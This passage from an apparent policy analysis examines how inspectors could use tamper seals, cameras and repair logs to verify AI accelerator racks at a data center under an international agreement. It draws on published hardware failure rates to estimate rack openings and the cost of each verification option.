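If 0.1% of the seals gave a false alarm each quarter, the inspectors would find an average of 1.4 false alarms on each visit. They would find 14 at a rate of 1%, and 84 at 6%, the rate in Sandia's Puck test batch.

Fourteen false alarms need not create much work, since inspectors would have to recheck only 1,008 accelerators, or 1% of the site. Deciding whether a single alarm came from a real opening is harder. If inspectors think there is a 5% chance that the state has opened fourteen of the 1,400 racks, the chance that it has opened any particular rack is only 0.05%. With d = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one alarm in a hundred would come from a real opening. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in eleven would.

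Inspectors would usually miss fourteen defeated seals if, knowing this, they dismissed single alarms as wear and tear and worried only about an unusual number of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would have more than 20 alarms in about one quarter out of twenty, so inspectors might set their threshold at 20. With d = 0.2, fourteen defeated seals would add only about three alarms to the usual fourteen. The total would exceed 20 about 17% of the time, even if each seal's chance of raising an alarm were independent of the others, although the inspectors would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one genuine sign of tampering.

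Inspectors therefore need to follow up every alarm at the rack, which is realistic only if false alarms are rare. The follow-up must also be able to detect the suspected violation. Rereading 72 identifiers will reveal a missing accelerator, but not a cable that someone added on day 20 and removed on day 80.

### How often do technicians open a rack?

Repairs would break far more seals than accidents would. At four openings per rack per year, technicians would open racks across the site about 5,600 times a year, or 15 times a day. By day 90, they would have done so about 1,380 times. If these openings were spread randomly, technicians would have opened 63% of the racks at least once, leaving only about 520 with their original seals.

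Operators don't appear to publish how often technicians open racks. The closest figure is in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which reports that about 2% of servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5% in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the accelerators. In most such cases, the vendor had to repair or replace the machine.

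IBM's servers had eight accelerators each, so the example site has the equivalent of 12,600 such servers. At IBM's rates, 8 to 21 of these servers would crash each day. If each crash led to one opening, technicians would open each rack between 2.2 and 5.5 times a year, so four openings a year is a reasonable guess.

Other published figures, which count interruptions to training, are higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 of Meta's accelerators. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 accelerators. Assuming eight accelerators per server, that is nearly three times the smaller job's rate per server.

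*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of two Meta clusters, reports 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days on one and 6.50 on the other. Technicians replaced accelerators about three times as often on the less reliable cluster, possibly because its work was more demanding. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with newer Nvidia accelerators. The highest figures come from a cost model, SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, which allows for 149 to 249 interruptions a month in a cluster of 5,184 accelerators.

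| Source | What it counts | Equivalent per day at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Server crashes, mostly needing physical repair | 8 to 21 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 accelerators | Interruptions to training | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 accelerators | Failures during training | 80 |
| Kokolis and colleagues | Failures of jobs on two clusters | 29 and 82 |
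| Lablup | Failures, including slow servers | 62 |
| SemiAnalysis | Interruptions in a cost model | 97 to 161 |

Many interruptions don't require anyone to touch the hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study with 256 accelerators. Ten of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded had error codes whose recommended response is a reset, reboot or restart.

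*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents over three months. It labels fewer than 1% of them as disk faults, accelerator memory errors or unavailable accelerators. Hardware faults may also have caused some of the far more numerous software errors, so the true share of incidents caused by hardware is probably higher.

On the other hand, one fault can take several openings to fix. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs machines that each have more than 100 replaceable parts. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first removes and reconnects the processor. If the machine still fails its tests, which take many hours, the technician replaces the processor, and after that the motherboard. If repairs took two openings on average, IBM's crash rates would imply 17 to 42 openings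 a day.

The newest racks may also need more attention than IBM's older servers. A 72-accelerator rack contains 18 four-accelerator trays and nine switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). If each accelerator tray crashed as often as one of IBM's eight-accelerator servers, that alone would double the number of crashes per accelerator. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) that the copper backplane connecting the accelerators in such racks was still not very reliable, even after extensive testing. They don't give a failure rate, and the racks may have improved since.

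A realistic range is therefore perhaps 8 to 40 openings a day. They probably wouldn't be spread evenly across racks. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. If repairs are similarly concentrated, more than 520 racks would keep their original seals until day 90. But the host state would also have a good excuse to keep opening a rack that was known to break down often.

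### Who closes the rack again?

If technicians close a repaired rack without a new seal, it may stay unsealed for most of the ninety days, which removes much of the benefit of sealing the racks. Suppose the inspectors want a 95% chance of catching a state that has removed accelerators from fourteen of the 1,400 racks. Without seals, they would need to reread every identifier in a random sample of about 270 racks.

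If inspectors trusted the seals, they could skip the 520 racks whose original seals were intact and sample about 170 of the other 880. Installing and examining 1,400 seals would save them from rechecking about 100 racks per visit. The seals would be worth the trouble only if someone maintained continuity of knowledge through each repair.

#### Resident inspectors

Inspectors who stayed at the site could examine the seal before each repair, watch the work and fit a new seal afterward. If two inspectors spent an hour on each opening, 15 openings a day would take 30 hours of staff time. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock would require about ten staff, each working 220 eight-hour days a year. The pair on duty could handle up to 24 openings a day if these were evenly spaced.

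At an illustrative $150,000 per person, the ten inspectors would cost $1.5 million a year. Patel and Nishball estimated that a single 72-accelerator rack cost about $3.9 million in 2025, including its share of networking and storage. A year of resident inspection would cost less than half the price of one of the 1,400 racks.

The main obstacle is that the host state may not consent to having foreign officials in the building day and night, watching its technicians handle its most valuable computers. The inspectors would also spend months among the people they watch, giving the state more time to befriend, pressure or bribe them. Rotating inspectors would help but would require more staff.

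#### Joint resealing under camera

It would be less intrusive for inspectors to come once a week. The host state's technicians would leave faulty machines alone until the visit, then open the racks in front of the inspectors while a camera recorded which parts were removed and installed. Both sides would watch the rack close, and the inspectors would fit the new seal.

The operator would need enough spare machines to cover for faulty ones until the next session. IBM kept about 10% of its servers as a buffer, and SemiAnalysis reports that top providers keep 2% to 6% of theirs for quick replacements. With weekly sessions, a faulty machine would wait 3.5 days on average. At IBM's crash rates, and if each fault put a whole rack out of use, 29 to 74 racks, or 2% to 5% of the site, would be waiting at any time. An operator with a typical reserve might have just enough spares.

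It makes sense to count the whole rack because a large model can depend on all of a rack's accelerators working closely together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that if a job uses accelerators in groups of 64, the failure of 0.1% of them can reduce the usable share of a cluster to 94%. Saving all repairs for the quarterly inspection would therefore sacrifice a lot of computing capacity. Even at IBM's average crash rate, more than 40% of the racks would contain a broken server by day 90.

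How much a weekly schedule would slow repairs depends on the operator. The simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumed a recovery time of three to five days after a hardware failure, so a 3.5-day wait for an inspector might roughly double the delay. But in *SIGMA* (2025), the average time to return a server to use fell from about 55 hours to 5 over several months, in a cluster where users kept backup machines. An operator that fast would find a 3.5-day wait hard to accept.

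Faults that take several attempts to fix are a bigger problem. If the inspectors seal the rack after each attempt and the machine then fails its tests, the technician has to wait another week to try again. A three-step repair could take three weeks. The inspectors could instead leave the rack unsealed and watch it by camera until the machine passes, then seal it on their next visit, but until then they would be relying on a camera in the host state's building.

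Cameras could also replace the weekly visits. The host state's technicians would fit the new seals themselves, and the inspectors would review the recordings later. If each opening took an hour, the cameras would record about 1,380 hours of video in ninety days, and watching a random tenth of it at normal speed would take one person more than three weeks. The host state would also have to hold roughly 1,400 unused seals each quarter, and inspectors would need to account for every one.

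#### Electronic seals that log each service

An electronic seal could stay on the rack through every repair, because an authorized opening only adds an entry to the seal's log. By day 90, the inspectors would have about 1,380 logged openings to compare with the operator's repair records.

Inspectors couldn't detect secret openings just by counting how many openings occurred. If repairs occur at random, the quarterly total would typically vary by about 37 in either direction, so fourteen extra openings would not be noticeable. Real failure rates vary much more than chance alone would produce. Kokolis and colleagues saw the rate on one of Meta's clusters range from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year.

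The inspectors would need to match each opening with evidence of a fault, such as a failed test, a broken part and camera pictures. This would expose a state that opened a rack with no repair on record. But a state could still take what it wanted during a genuine repair, or damage a machine on purpose so that it needed one. If a technician had the doors open for 40 minutes, the log can't show whether they replaced one tray or removed two.

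Even so, the log would help inspectors choose what to recheck. They could focus on racks that technicians had opened unusually often, at odd hours or for longer than the reported repair should take, and pick a few others at random. The seals would also break down occasionally. If the IAEA's 99.9% availability figure applied to each seal for each quarter, one or two of the 1,400 would fail between visits.

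#### Sealing the hall instead of the racks

If inspectors sealed only the doors of the site's four halls, they would need 24 seals, and repairs wouldn't break any rack seals. But technicians would enter each hall nearly four times a day for repairs alone, so each hall would still need at least one door guarded rather than sealed.

Hall seals would produce fewer false alarms than rack seals, but each would take far more work to resolve. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 24 hall seals would give about one false alarm a year. Inspectors would then have to recheck 25,200 accelerators, an average of about 6,000 a quarter, compared with about 1,000 a quarter for rack seals at the same rate.

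Guarding the exit makes the most sense if the agreement mainly requires accelerators to stay at the site. Fifteen repairs a day might mean about fifteen parts leaving the halls, few enough for inspectors to check each one and record its identifier. They could then use fewer rack seals, or none. If the agreement also limits how the accelerators connect to one another, inspectors would still need seals or cameras on the switch racks.
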